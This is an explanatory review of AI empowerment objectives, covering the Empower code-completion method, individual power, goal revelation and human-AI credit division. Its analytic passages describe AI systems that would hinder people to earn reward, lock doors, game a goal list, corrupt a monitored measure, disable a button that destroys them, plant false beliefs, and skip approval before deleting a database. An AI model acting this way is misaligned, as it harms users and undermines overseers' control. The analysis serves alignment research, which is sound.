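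The limit also gives the assistant a reason to make people less predictable. When a person always takes the shorter of two corridors, their choice carries 0 bits. If the assistant puts an obstacle in the shorter corridor so that both routes take equally long, the person may start choosing between them at random, and their choice then carries 1 bit. The person can still take either corridor, so their human empowerment with respect to the choice of corridor hasn't changed. But the assistant has earned a reward for taking away their quick route.

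The simulated humans in Myers and colleagues' experiments varied their actions enough for ESR to learn. In an example training run on the grid, the estimated mutual information soon rose above 0 and stayed positive. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies effective empowerment to assistants that help people write code, where much of what a person types next is easy to predict. There, the bound helps identify which parts of the work the assistant can take over without removing much of the person's influence.

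## Training a coding assistant to leave decisions to the human

Code completion tools suggest the next stretch of a program while someone types, and the programmer can press a key to accept the suggestion or keep typing to ignore it. Long suggestions often start well but then include a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Ellis, Myers and colleagues, was published in October 2025 and presented at the ICML conference in 2026. It introduces Empower, a method meant to make the tool stop before it makes such an assumption. Empower trains an assistant to write the predictable text and leave the rest to the programmer.

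### Where the assistant stops

A large language model (LLM) generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprisal of a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a nearly certain token has almost none. The surprisals of the tokens in a passage add up to the passage's negative log-likelihood.

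Empower starts from finished programs. It picks a random point in a program and looks at what the programmer wrote next. From this text it takes the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ π̂(continuation | code so far) < η,

where π̂ is the probability under an LLM and η is a threshold. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, then teaches the assistant to write that much and stop. Nobody has to rate suggestions. The LLM that supplies the probabilities sees only the code so far and not the problem that the programmer is solving.

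Suppose a program contains a list called `scores`, and the programmer has just typed `for i in`. The finished program goes on to pick out the scores above 80. With made-up probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Next token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Running total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range` | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| `(` | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| `len` | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
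| `(` | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| `scores` | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| `)):` | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| `if` | 0.20 | 2.32 | 2.56 |
| `scores` | 0.85 | 0.23 | 2.79 |
| `[i]` | 0.97 | 0.04 | 2.84 |
| `>` | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.84 |
| `80` | 0.05 | 4.32 | 8.16 |

In their simulations, Ellis and colleagues set η to 0.32, so the LLM must give the whole continuation a probability above 80%. The training example therefore ends at the colon. Almost anyone who had typed `for i in` would continue the same way up to that point. After it, a programmer might filter the scores, add them up or print them. An assistant that kept writing would have to choose among these programs, and the programmer would have to delete the result if it chose wrongly.

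In their study with real people, Ellis and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which accepts any continuation with a probability above 1 in 16. In the example, the text would then continue through the `>` sign and leave only the number to the programmer. What counts as a decision depends heavily on the threshold η. The text can also stop where there is no decision to make, because small surprises add up. For example, 32 tokens of 0.01 bits each are enough to reach the lower threshold.

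### From predictable text to empowerment

As in ESR, the uncertainty about a person's next action limits the information it can carry. Empower estimates this uncertainty by the surprisal of the next token. For the human's next token h, the code so far s and the later text s⁺,

I(h; s⁺ | s) ≤ H(h | s) ≈ −log₂ π̂(h | s).

The left side is the human's effective empowerment. If the right side is small, the assistant can write the token without taking much influence from the human, who then reaches a real choice sooner.

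The inequality supports the first half of this argument better than the second, because it guarantees that predictable text carries little influence but not that surprising text carries a lot. In the paper's model, the two sides are equal because Ellis and colleagues look only one step ahead and the state is the program text, which includes the token the human just typed. Anyone who sees the text therefore knows the token. But this is influence over the text, and influence over what the program does when it runs can be much smaller.

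One further approximation behind the ≈ sign is that Empower uses only what the human actually wrote, while entropy is the average surprisal of everything they might have written. If programmers choose one option 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is either 0.15 or 3.32 bits. These errors average out over many programs, but where each training example ends depends on a single estimate. Ellis and colleagues call the approximation rough and defend it on the grounds that it works.

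The LLM also stands in for the programmer, since nobody knows how likely a person was to write each token. Even the finished programs in the experiments were written by a model, Google's Gemma-3-27B, as attempts at 4,138 competitive programming problems, including attempts that failed. Human code may give different results. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared programs by people and by three LLMs and found that, ignoring the choice of names, the human programs were the least predictable in every language it covered. The same threshold would probably cut human programs into shorter pieces.

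Finally, Ellis and colleagues assume that people would accept a suggestion that matches what they were going to write. This is reasonable for the training examples, but a working assistant has to guess what the person will write and may be wrong.

### Results with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 competitive programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. A large LLM played the programmer and had access to the problem. The assistant was a smaller LLM with access only to the code. In each of up to 50 rounds, the programmer accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion, then added up to 10 tokens of its own. The baselines included assistants fine-tuned to write the programmer's next 10 or 20 tokens, and assistants without fine-tuning, with and without a length limit. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the final program passed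 every test.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Fine-tuned, 10 tokens | Fine-tuned, 20 tokens | Untrained, 10 tokens | Untrained, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
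| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 17.4 | 16.1 |

Empower came first in all six rows, although in the fifth its lead over the best alternative is within the margin of error. The fine-tuned assistants learned from the same kind of text as Empower and differed in where each example ended, so the stopping rule seems to matter more than the fine-tuning. With Llama as the programmer, fine-tuning an assistant to write 10 tokens gave lower pass rates than cutting the untrained one off at 10 tokens.

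The October 2025 abstract includes an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the ICML abstract omits that figure. The gain over the 20-token version, calculated from the pass rates in the table, is 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama.

An assistant's acceptance rate was a poor guide to how much it helped. The Llama programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from the untrained Llama assistant with a 10-token limit and 32% of those from Empower, but solved far more problems with Empower. The simulated programmers also couldn't change code once it was in the program, which makes overlong suggestions more harmful to them than to people, who can delete bad code after accepting it. Ellis and colleagues don't report how often the simulated programmers succeeded alone, and a 70-billion-parameter model may not need help from one with 8 billion, so Empower might be helping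 them or only interfering less than the other assistants.

### Results with eighteen people

In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, such as simulating a player who walks across a grid with lava squares. They spent 25 minutes on it without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. Both assistants were versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with Empower, and the other had no additional training and was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Ellis and colleagues chose this pair because people in a pilot study tended to prefer them.

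Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more (p = 0.015). This p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided one would give 0.03. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. The editor also logged what people did:

| | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
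| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower made 38% fewer suggestions than the other assistant, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate (p = 0.0002). The p-value probably overstates the certainty, because it is about what one gets by treating nearly 10,000 suggestions as independent, when only 18 people were deciding whether to accept them. Each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant.

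People also deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower (p = 0.012), but its suggestions were 47% shorter, which left less to delete. The reduction could come from stopping at decisions or just from writing less, and the study can't distinguish the two because it didn't test an assistant that wrote equally short suggestions without regard to predictability. The participants had also already spent 25 minutes on the problem and probably knew what they wanted to write, which suits an assistant that finishes lines. The paper doesn't report whether they solved the problem more often or faster with Empower, so the evidence from real people is limited to which assistant they liked and whose text they kept.

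### Counting tokens and counting bits

An assistant that writes all the predictable text may write most of the program. Suppose a program has 1,000 tokens, of which 900 carry 0.1 bits each and 100 carry 3 bits each. If the assistant writes the 900 and the human writes the 100, the human contributes 10% of the program's length but 77% of its information (300 of 390 bits). Neither figure includes the choices people make by rejecting suggestions.

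The 77% would be a good measure of the human's influence if surprising tokens were the ones that mattered, and sometimes they are. *EARL* (2025) studied LLMs that write code for hardware design and found that the most uncertain tokens were those that govern control and timing, while routine syntax was almost certain. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) similarly reports that a minority of uncertain "forking tokens" in LLMs' written reasoning steer what follows.

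But tokens can be surprising for reasons that don't affect the program. *Back to the Future* (2026) shows that changing only a variable's name, with the preceding code held fixed, changes the measured surprisal, even though the program runs exactly as before. If 60 of the human's 100 tokens were variable names, 180 of their 300 bits would have no effect on what the program does. Without those bits, the human's share would fall from 77% to 57%.

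Unsurprising tokens can also matter a great deal. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers LLM-written code that contained mistakes. In one example, the LLM's least probable tokens included a harmless function name but not the mistake, a 1 that should have been −1. Highlighting improbable tokens did not help the programmers, but they worked faster when the highlights marked tokens that other programmers had changed when correcting the same code.

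A more direct test of a token's influence is to change it and check whether the result differs. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) does this for written reasoning by replacing uncertain tokens and letting the model continue. The test is useful because high uncertainty may only mean that a model is splitting probability between near-synonyms such as "company" and "company's". For code, one could run both versions of the program. This would take far more computation than reading off probabilities, and Empower's appeal is largely that it needs so little.

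### Agents that carry out whole tasks

Inline suggestions are no longer the main way people program with AI. In March 2025, the code editor Cursor had 2.5 times as many tab-completion users as agent users, according to InfoQ (2026). By February 2026, agent users outnumbered tab users two to one, daily.dev reports. *Agentic Much?* (2026) defines a coding agent as an LLM that runs in a loop with tools and tries to complete a given goal. An agent can edit files, run tests and correct its own mistakes before the person sees anything.

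Empower's threshold doesn't carry over to this setting. At 0.1 bits per token, an assistant with a threshold of 4 would have to stop after about 40 tokens, while an agent may write thousands. The human also no longer writes the surprising tokens. Their decisions are mostly in the instructions, and the agent makes the rest. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent Claude Code. In those sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An LLM identified the decisions and judged who made each one, and the percentages count trivial and crucial decisions equally.

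The idea of stopping at decisions may still apply. Ellis and colleagues suggest that an agent could predict which actions the human would take and take them itself. It would then stop only where the human's choice is hard to predict. Stopping usually means asking a question, which Ellis and colleagues wanted to avoid because questions interrupt people, but an interruption every few minutes is easier to justify than one in every line. Claude Code already stops by itself, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 35% of these stops offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that the stops may not come at the right moments.

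*Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of missing information affect an agent's success, then uses the results to train the agent to ask about the kinds that matter. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), an agent must ask a simulated client all its questions before writing any code. It therefore can't ask about decisions that only come up during the work, which are the ones Empower is meant to catch.

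Relying on predictability to decide when to ask would be risky for an agent that can do more than write text. In another 11% of its stops, Claude Code asks for approval before an action. If someone approves 99 requests out of 100, each answer carries only 0.08 bits of information on average, so an agent that followed Empower's logic would stop asking, even though the one request they would refuse might be to delete a database.

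## Influence that does not help people reach their goals

Empowerment does not account for people's goals, so someone who approves or refuses the deletion of a database may transmit no more bits than someone who picks one of two fonts. Two papers from 2026 work out how much a person's influence can differ from their ability to reach their goals. One defines a measure of power based on goals, and the other proves how this measure relates to empowerment.

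### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, follow the economist Amartya Sen in judging people's position by what they are able to achieve. They treat a goal as a set of states that would satisfy the person, such as all the states in which the person is at home. The AI makes no guess about which goal a particular person has. It considers many possible goals and estimates, for each one, the probability that the person would reach it if they pursued it. Each step of delay multiplies this probability by a factor γ slightly below 1, because goals can become irrelevant over time. With γ = 0.9, a goal that someone is certain to reach in two steps gets a value of 0.81. This value is the person's capability C(g) for the goal g, and individual power combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

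I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can reach any one of k goals immediately and for certain has log₂ k bits of individual power.

Suppose a traveller can buy a ticket to Rome or a ticket to Oslo. Ignoring delay, the traveller's capability is 1 for each of these cities and 0 for Paris and Madrid. A second traveller also chooses between two tickets, but a coin toss decides whether the first goes to Rome or Paris and whether the second goes to Oslo or Madrid, so all four capabilities are ½. With ζ = 2, the first traveller has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of individual power and the second has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Both have 1 bit of empowerment, because the destination always shows which ticket they bought. The second traveller has as much influence as the first but can't be sure of reaching any particular city.

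With ζ = 1, the two travellers would have the same individual power. Heitzig and Potham rule this out by requiring that power increase when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Their other requirements fix the rest of the formula. Delaying all goals equally must not change which of two situations gives a person more power. Power in two unrelated situations must also add up, and this requirement leads to the logarithm. They also combine the individual power of several people, but comparing it with empowerment requires only the version for one person.

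Capability depends on how people behave, including their mistakes. For example, if every item on a menu is a possible goal, a noisily rational person might be about 20 times as likely to pick the item they want as each other item (β = 3). With 19 items, they get what they want 53% of the time and have 2.4 bits of individual power. With 100 items, they succeed 17% of the time and have 1.5 bits, but their empowerment rises from 4.2 to 6.6 bits because its definition ignores mistakes. An AI that maximised individual power would stop adding items at about 19.

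Human mistakes also give such an AI a reason to ask for confirmation. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and conflicting answers send them back to the start. With γ = 0.99, asking for confirmation once raises the person's capability from 0.89 to 0.96, while asking twice lowers it slightly because of the delay. A coding agent that followed this reasoning could have reason to keep asking for approval even if it could easily predict the answers.

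### From individual power to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, connect the two measures through a quantity they call goal revelation. A person has one of N possible goals and keeps it for a fixed number of steps. An observer considers all N equally likely at first, knows how the person would behave for each of them, and watches the states that the world passes through. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and this sequence of states, or how much the observer learns about what the person was after. It can't exceed log₂ N. The main theorem is a chain of inequalities:

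floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ effective empowerment ≤ empowerment.

The floor rises with individual power. Effective empowerment here means the directed information from the person's actions to the whole sequence of states, so merely reacting to what happens doesn't count as influence.

The last inequality holds because effective empowerment can never exceed the maximum.

The middle one holds because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so the states can't contain more information about the goal than the actions do. Effective empowerment is larger when people also do things that their goal doesn't explain, such as taking a random detour.

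The first inequality starts from a simple way of guessing. If people usually attain the goal they pursue, the observer can look at which goal came true and guess that the person was pursuing it. This guess is rarely wrong, so the states must contain a lot of information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the minimum amount for a given error rate:

floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1), with e = 1 − 2^I / N.

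Here e is the highest error rate compatible with the person's individual power I, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If e is at least as high as the error rate of random guessing, the lower bound is 0. For someone who attains each of four possible goals 90% of the time, with ζ = 1 and no discounting, I is about 1.85 bits and e is 0.1. The observer then learns at least 1.37 of the 2 available bits. This part of the theorem requires that no sequence of states satisfies two goals, because otherwise the observer's guess would be ambiguous.

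High individual power therefore guarantees a certain amount of empowerment. The reverse is false, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give one counterexample for each way it fails.

### Seven useless switches

A person stands in a hub with four doors and a board of seven switches. They want to enter one of the four rooms and don't care about the switches. They have three steps, and in each they can try a door, flip a switch or wait. The AI can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both.

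If the switches work, the person has eight options in each step, since they can flip one of the seven switches or change nothing. Three steps allow 8³ = 512 distinguishable sequences, which gives 9 bits of empowerment. If the doors work, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three times or stay in the hub throughout. These 13 possibilities give 3.70 bits.

| | Switches work | Doors work |
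|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over the whole sequence of states | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Empowerment over the final state only | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Effective empowerment while the person tries to reach a room | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goals the person can attain | none | all four |

An AI that maximised empowerment would lock the doors. It would make the same choice under the original 2005 definition, which depends only on the final state. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

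The example is artificial, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that real surroundings resemble it in that people have few and coarse goals compared with the number of states the world can be in. For example, people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies. Similarly, changing the variable names in a program makes no difference to the result. Myers and colleagues proved a link between empowerment and reward, but their proof doesn't cover such cases because it assumes that goals are spread evenly over all states.

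An assistant trained on effective empowerment would do better here. Someone who only tries the doors has no influence while the doors are locked, so the assistant would open them. But this works only if the person ignores the switches. If they gave up on the doors and flipped switches at random out of boredom, their effective empowerment would rise to about 8.4 bits, and the assistant would have a reason to keep the doors locked.

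### Two swapped goals

The other counterexample concerns goals that are visible in the outcome but never attained. A drinks machine might have one button for tea and one for coffee, and deliver the right drink 90% of the time and otherwise nothing. An observer can tell what the person wanted whenever a drink appears and learns nothing otherwise, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits, above the floor of 0.53 bits.

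Now someone swaps the wires, so that the tea button delivers coffee and the coffee button delivers tea. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal from the drink, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. Empowerment also stays at 0.9 bits. But the person gets what they want 0% of the time, and the floor drops to 0. An AI trained to maximise any of these information measures would earn the same reward with either wiring.

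The result assumes that the person's behaviour doesn't change. But anyone who has received coffee instead of tea a few times will start pressing the other button, which brings their success rate back to 90%. If the wiring changed at random from day to day, people couldn't adapt, but the observer couldn't infer their goal either, so goal revelation would fall. The blind spot is worst for choices that people make only once or whose results they see too late to learn from.

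Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that Reddy, Levine and Dragan met a version of this problem in 2022, when they pointed out that scrambling the keys of an assistive interface leaves the information between a user's commands and the next state unchanged. They added a term to the objective that favours interfaces where people's commands depend clearly on the situation, assuming that people give noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive. Measuring capability does not require this assumption, because capability falls as soon as people stop getting what they pursue.

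### How often the measures agree

Counterexamples show what can happen but not how common it is, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the simulated person had eight actions, each of which led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person took whichever action was most likely to produce the one they wanted.

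The states had 0.585 bits of empowerment on average, of which 0.497 bits was goal revelation, and the average floor was 0.274 bits. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. The same state was best for both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8% of environments.

With 50 states to choose from, two unrelated measures would agree only 2% of the time, far less often than in the coin flip to which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this. The disagreements also tended to be small. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked above 96% of the others in goal revelation. Empowerment and the floor had an average rank correlation of 0.58, which means they put roughly four out of five pairs of states in the same order. Because the floor rises with individual power, empowerment and individual power also order roughly four out of five pairs the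 same way.

These environments favour agreement because every outcome is a possible goal and nothing is swapped. Even so, two goals had the same best action in a third of the states, so no observer could have told them apart. The agreement also weakened as the number of actions and outcomes grew. In a large world with many irrelevant outcomes, empowerment would probably be a worse guide than it was here.

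### What it takes to measure goals

Empowerment has a practical advantage over the other two measures because its definition doesn't involve goals. Individual power and goal revelation require a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one.

The AI's choice can depend on which goals are on the list. Suppose a designer adds seven goals to the example with the locked doors, one for turning on each switch. The person can now attain seven goals with the switches working and four with the doors working. Ignoring delay, their individual power is 2.8 bits in the first case and 2 bits in the second, so an AI that maximised it would also lock the doors. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list from what large language models have learned about human goals in general, which requires no data about the individual, but they warn that the AI's developers could end up with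 a convenient but inaccurate list, or with a flattering model of how people behave. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that an AI able to influence the list could game it.

Individual power can also be high when a person has no influence. Suppose the possible goals are a warm room, a bright room and a quiet room, and the AI keeps the room warm, bright and quiet whatever the person does. All three capabilities are 1, which gives 1.6 bits of individual power, but the person's empowerment is 0. This is possible because the goals can all come true together, which Heitzig and Potham's definition permits.

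A second bound by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues deals with this problem. It compares two rates: how often people attain the goal they pursue (p), and how often the same events would satisfy a goal picked at random from the list (q). Goal revelation is at least

p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

In the warm, bright and quiet room, both rates are 100% and the bound is 0. For the drinks machine, p is 90% and q is 45%, because the machine delivers one of the two drinks nine times in ten, and the bound is 0.65 bits. With the wires swapped, p is 0% and the bound is 0.86 bits, so one must also check that people do better than chance. Both rates can come from logs of real use if the logs include which goal each person pursued and which goals came true. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the bound for monitoring but advise against training on it, because an AI rewarded according to a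 measurement has a reason to corrupt it.

They don't consider any of the three quantities safe as an AI's only objective. Heitzig and Potham are more hopeful about individual power, but they expect an AI that maximises it to have some unwelcome incentives. In their analysis, the AI would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because losing it permanently would leave people with less power. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate.

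### Is empowering people enough?

Before these theorems, Jacob Cannell (2022) argued in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that a safe AI doesn't need an accurate model of human values and "simply needs to empower us". The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that money, knowledge, health and influence are useful for almost any long-term goal. Over a long enough horizon, the best plan for achieving a person's goals would then begin the same way as the best plan for empowering them. Human values also change, so errors in a model of them would grow with time, while empowerment would remain useful whatever people came to want.

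Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, objected that people want power mostly so they can use it. He argues that an AI that maximised human empowerment would always preserve people's power for later, so it would never let them "cash in" that power for fun, beauty or friendship. It might also change people so that they no longer wanted to. Byrnes imagines a system of automated contracts that coordinates people better than trust does. If people with such a system would be more empowered without feelings of friendship, the AI would have a reason to remove those feelings.

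In replies that Byrnes included in the post, Cannell compares this to the choice between spending and saving. An AI could maximise people's empowerment up to a fixed date, such as 2048, and be indifferent to how they used it afterwards. Byrnes accepts that this would avoid the hoarding problem. Cannell would also give the AI a learned model of what people want in the short term and a conservative definition of humanity that keeps it from changing people too much. These additions bring back some of the knowledge about values that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary. Byrnes suspects that with good enough additions, the AI wouldn't need empowerment as a separate aim, because it would empower people anyway to help them flourish.

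A commenter on Cannell's post similarly argued that people sometimes want to commit themselves even though it leaves them with fewer options, as do tourists on a deep-sea submarine trip and protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree. The commenter also cited the lunar lander copilot that hovered when its empowerment bonus was too large. Cannell answered that the game is too short to test the argument. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of work to do on the ground, landing safely would keep more options open than hovering. The commenter replied that it is difficult to choose how far ahead the AI should look, since one that looks too far ahead would never let anyone spend their money. Cannell conceded that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, which is why the post's title includes "almost".

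The locked doors are evidence against the idea that a longer horizon solves the problem. Each further step adds 3 bits to the empowerment that the switches provide. Over 100 steps, the person would have 300 bits with the switches working but would still not reach a room, compared with 8.6 bits with the doors working. But Cannell's argument is about things like money, which people can exchange for much of what they want, and nobody can exchange the position of a switch for anything. How well empowerment works as an objective therefore depends on how much of a person's influence can be exchanged in this way. Neither the theorems nor the small simulations show how much that is in the real world.

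Cannell also notes that some sequence of keystrokes would give any internet user control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. This money counts as within the user's reach when power is measured by channel capacity, even though the influence is worthless because the user could never work out what to type. Cannell suggests counting only what a person could feasibly do, but this requires a model of the person, which is part of why individual power is hard to calculate.

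Heitzig and Potham propose a compromise between empowering people and inferring their goals. The AI could start by giving every possible goal the same weight, then shift weight towards the goals the person seems to have. If it learned slowly and forgot some of what it had learned, it would keep many options open for people who change their minds. If it learned quickly, it would behave more like an assistant based on goal inference, with the same risk of settling on the wrong goal.

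## How a team's empowerment can rise while the human's share falls

Human empowerment and individual power both describe what one person can do. An AI assistant can also act, so a person and an AI together can often bring about far more outcomes than the person could alone. As the team's influence grows, the person's own influence may grow, stay the same or shrink. To tell these cases apart, we need to measure the whole team's influence and have a rule for dividing it between the person and the AI.

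### Treating the team as one agent

Nothing in the 2005 definition of empowerment requires all the actions to come from one body. Write A_H for the human's action, A_R for the AI's action and S for the resulting state. The joint empowerment of the team in a starting state s is

E_joint(s) = max I(A_H, A_R; S | s),

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions of pairs of actions. Human empowerment maximises only over A_H and leaves the AI's policy as it is. It can never exceed joint empowerment, because anything the outcome reveals about the human's action is also information about the pair.

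Human empowerment therefore changes when the AI's behavior changes, but joint empowerment stays the same because it depends on what the pair could do, not on what they actually do.

The definition of joint empowerment also assumes perfect coordination, as if a single agent controlled two bodies and could match their actions at every moment. A human and an AI can coordinate this well only if they communicate or anticipate each other, so a real team will often fall short of its joint empowerment.

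### Three ways to count the human's part

To divide the team's influence, take the behaviour of both members as given. The chain rule of information theory then splits the joint information into two parts:

I(A_H, A_R; S) = I(A_H; S) + I(A_R; S | A_H).

The first part is what the human's action reveals about the outcome on its own. The second is what the AI's action adds for an observer who already knows the human's. (The formulas from here on omit the starting state, which stays the same.) Starting with the AI gives the same total but usually a different split:

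I(A_H, A_R; S) = I(A_R; S) + I(A_H; S | A_R).

The human's part therefore depends on the order. It is the own contribution, I(A_H; S), if we treat the AI's action as unknown, and the conditional contribution, I(A_H; S | A_R), if we treat that action as known. Dividing either one by the joint information gives a human share.

Research on assistance uses both versions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average over the AI's actions, which gives the own version. The ESR reward accounts for the AI's action, so it follows the conditional version.

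A third option is the average of the two:

φ_H = ½ [I(A_H; S) + I(A_H; S | A_R)]

φ_R = ½ [I(A_R; S) + I(A_R; S | A_H)].

These averaged contributions always add up to the joint information. By the chain rule, the first term of φ_H and the second term of φ_R sum to half the joint information, and the remaining two terms sum to the other half. The proof holds for any behaviour, even when one member reacts to the other.

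With two members, this average is the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from cooperative game theory. The rule credits each member with what they add to the group's achievement, averaged over every order in which the members could join. *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2019) explains that only this rule meets four requirements. The parts must add up to the total, members who make no difference must get nothing, interchangeable members must get the same, and the division must be linear in what the groups achieve. Machine learning researchers use the same rule to measure how much a prediction depends on each of its inputs. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) shows that for an ideal predictor, an input's Shapley value is a weighted average of conditional mutual informations. With two inputs, this average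 is φ.

Weighting the orders equally is a choice. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek, 2022) studies wider families of rules, including some that weight the orders differently. For a human and an AI, putting all the weight on the order that starts with the human gives the human their own contribution and the AI everything that depends on both. Putting it all on the other order does the reverse. Equal weights give each of them the average of their shares under the two orders.

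### Two switches and one lamp

Many staircases have a light with a switch at the top and another at the bottom. Flipping either one changes the light. Suppose a person controls the lower switch and an AI the upper one, and the light is on whenever the switches are in different positions. In logic, this is the exclusive-or function:

S = A_H XOR A_R.

If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other, the light carries 1 bit of information about the two positions together. The person's position alone gives no information about the light, because the AI's position makes on and off equally likely. Once the AI's position is known, the person's position determines whether the light is on.

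| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Own contribution | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Conditional contribution | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Averaged contribution | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

The human share is thus 0%, 100% or 50%, depending on the definition. The definition that best describes the person's control depends on what they can see. If they see the AI's switch before touching their own, they can always get the light they want, which matches the conditional figure, but if they can't see it, they have no control over the light. An AI can therefore give people control just by making its actions visible in advance.

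The average hides this difference and another one. Suppose the upper switch alone controls the light and the person copies whatever the AI does. The person's switch position then predicts the light perfectly, but adds no information once the AI's position is known. The own contribution is 1 bit and the conditional contribution is 0, so the average is again 0.5 bits. The person gets half the credit despite having no influence on the light, like the person tapping along with the blinking lamp.

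Contributions under fixed behaviour can therefore measure influence only if the human's actions don't depend on the AI's. When the two actions are independent, the conditional contribution is never smaller than the own contribution, and the difference is I(A_H; A_R | S), the information that each action provides about the other once the outcome is known. A conditional contribution smaller than the own contribution is a sign that the actions are correlated.

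Some researchers prefer not to divide joint effects between the members. Ay and colleagues give the pair a separate share, which contains only the information in three-way relationships between the two inputs and the outcome. In the staircase example, their method assigns 0 bits to each member and 1 bit to the pair. When both members carry the same bit, it assigns half a bit to each and 0 bits to the pair.

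Ay and colleagues' method can assign nothing to the pair even when both members are needed. Suppose an agent deletes a file only if it proposes the deletion and a person approves it, and each says yes half the time, independently. The outcome carries 0.81 bits about the two decisions. The person's decision alone contributes 0.31 bits, because a refusal settles the outcome and an approval leaves it open. The person's contribution is 0.5 bits once the agent's decision is known, and the average of the two figures is 0.41. Their method also gives each member 0.41 bits, which leaves nothing for the pair.

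Partial information decomposition splits the total further, into four parts: information unique to the human, information unique to the AI, redundant information that either one would provide, and synergistic information that takes both. Riedl and Rosas (2026) apply it to human-AI teams in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. The human's own contribution is their unique part plus the redundant part, and their conditional contribution is their unique part plus the synergistic part. The average of the two therefore gives the human all of their unique part and half of the redundant and synergistic parts.

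The finer split requires a definition of redundancy, because there are only three equations for its four parts, and no definition suits every case. A common one sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two own contributions. But if the person controls one lamp and the AI controls another, this rule gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information for either, even though each has sole control of a lamp. Riedl and Rosas warn that the rule may not be appropriate in general. The own, conditional and averaged contributions don't require a definition of redundancy.

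### Why capacities need not add up

The proof that averaged contributions add up relies on using the same behaviour in every term, but empowerment can use a different behaviour in each because each term is maximised separately. Human empowerment uses the human behaviour that carries the most information given what the AI does, the AI's empowerment does the same with the roles reversed, and joint empowerment uses the best behaviour for the pair.

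On the staircase, joint empowerment is always 1 bit, since the light is either on or off. If both switches normally stay where they are, either the person or the AI could control the light completely, so each has 1 bit of empowerment and the sum is 2 bits. If both flip their switches at random and unseen, neither has any empowerment and the sum is 0. The individual empowerments can therefore add up to more or less than the joint empowerment they are supposed to divide.

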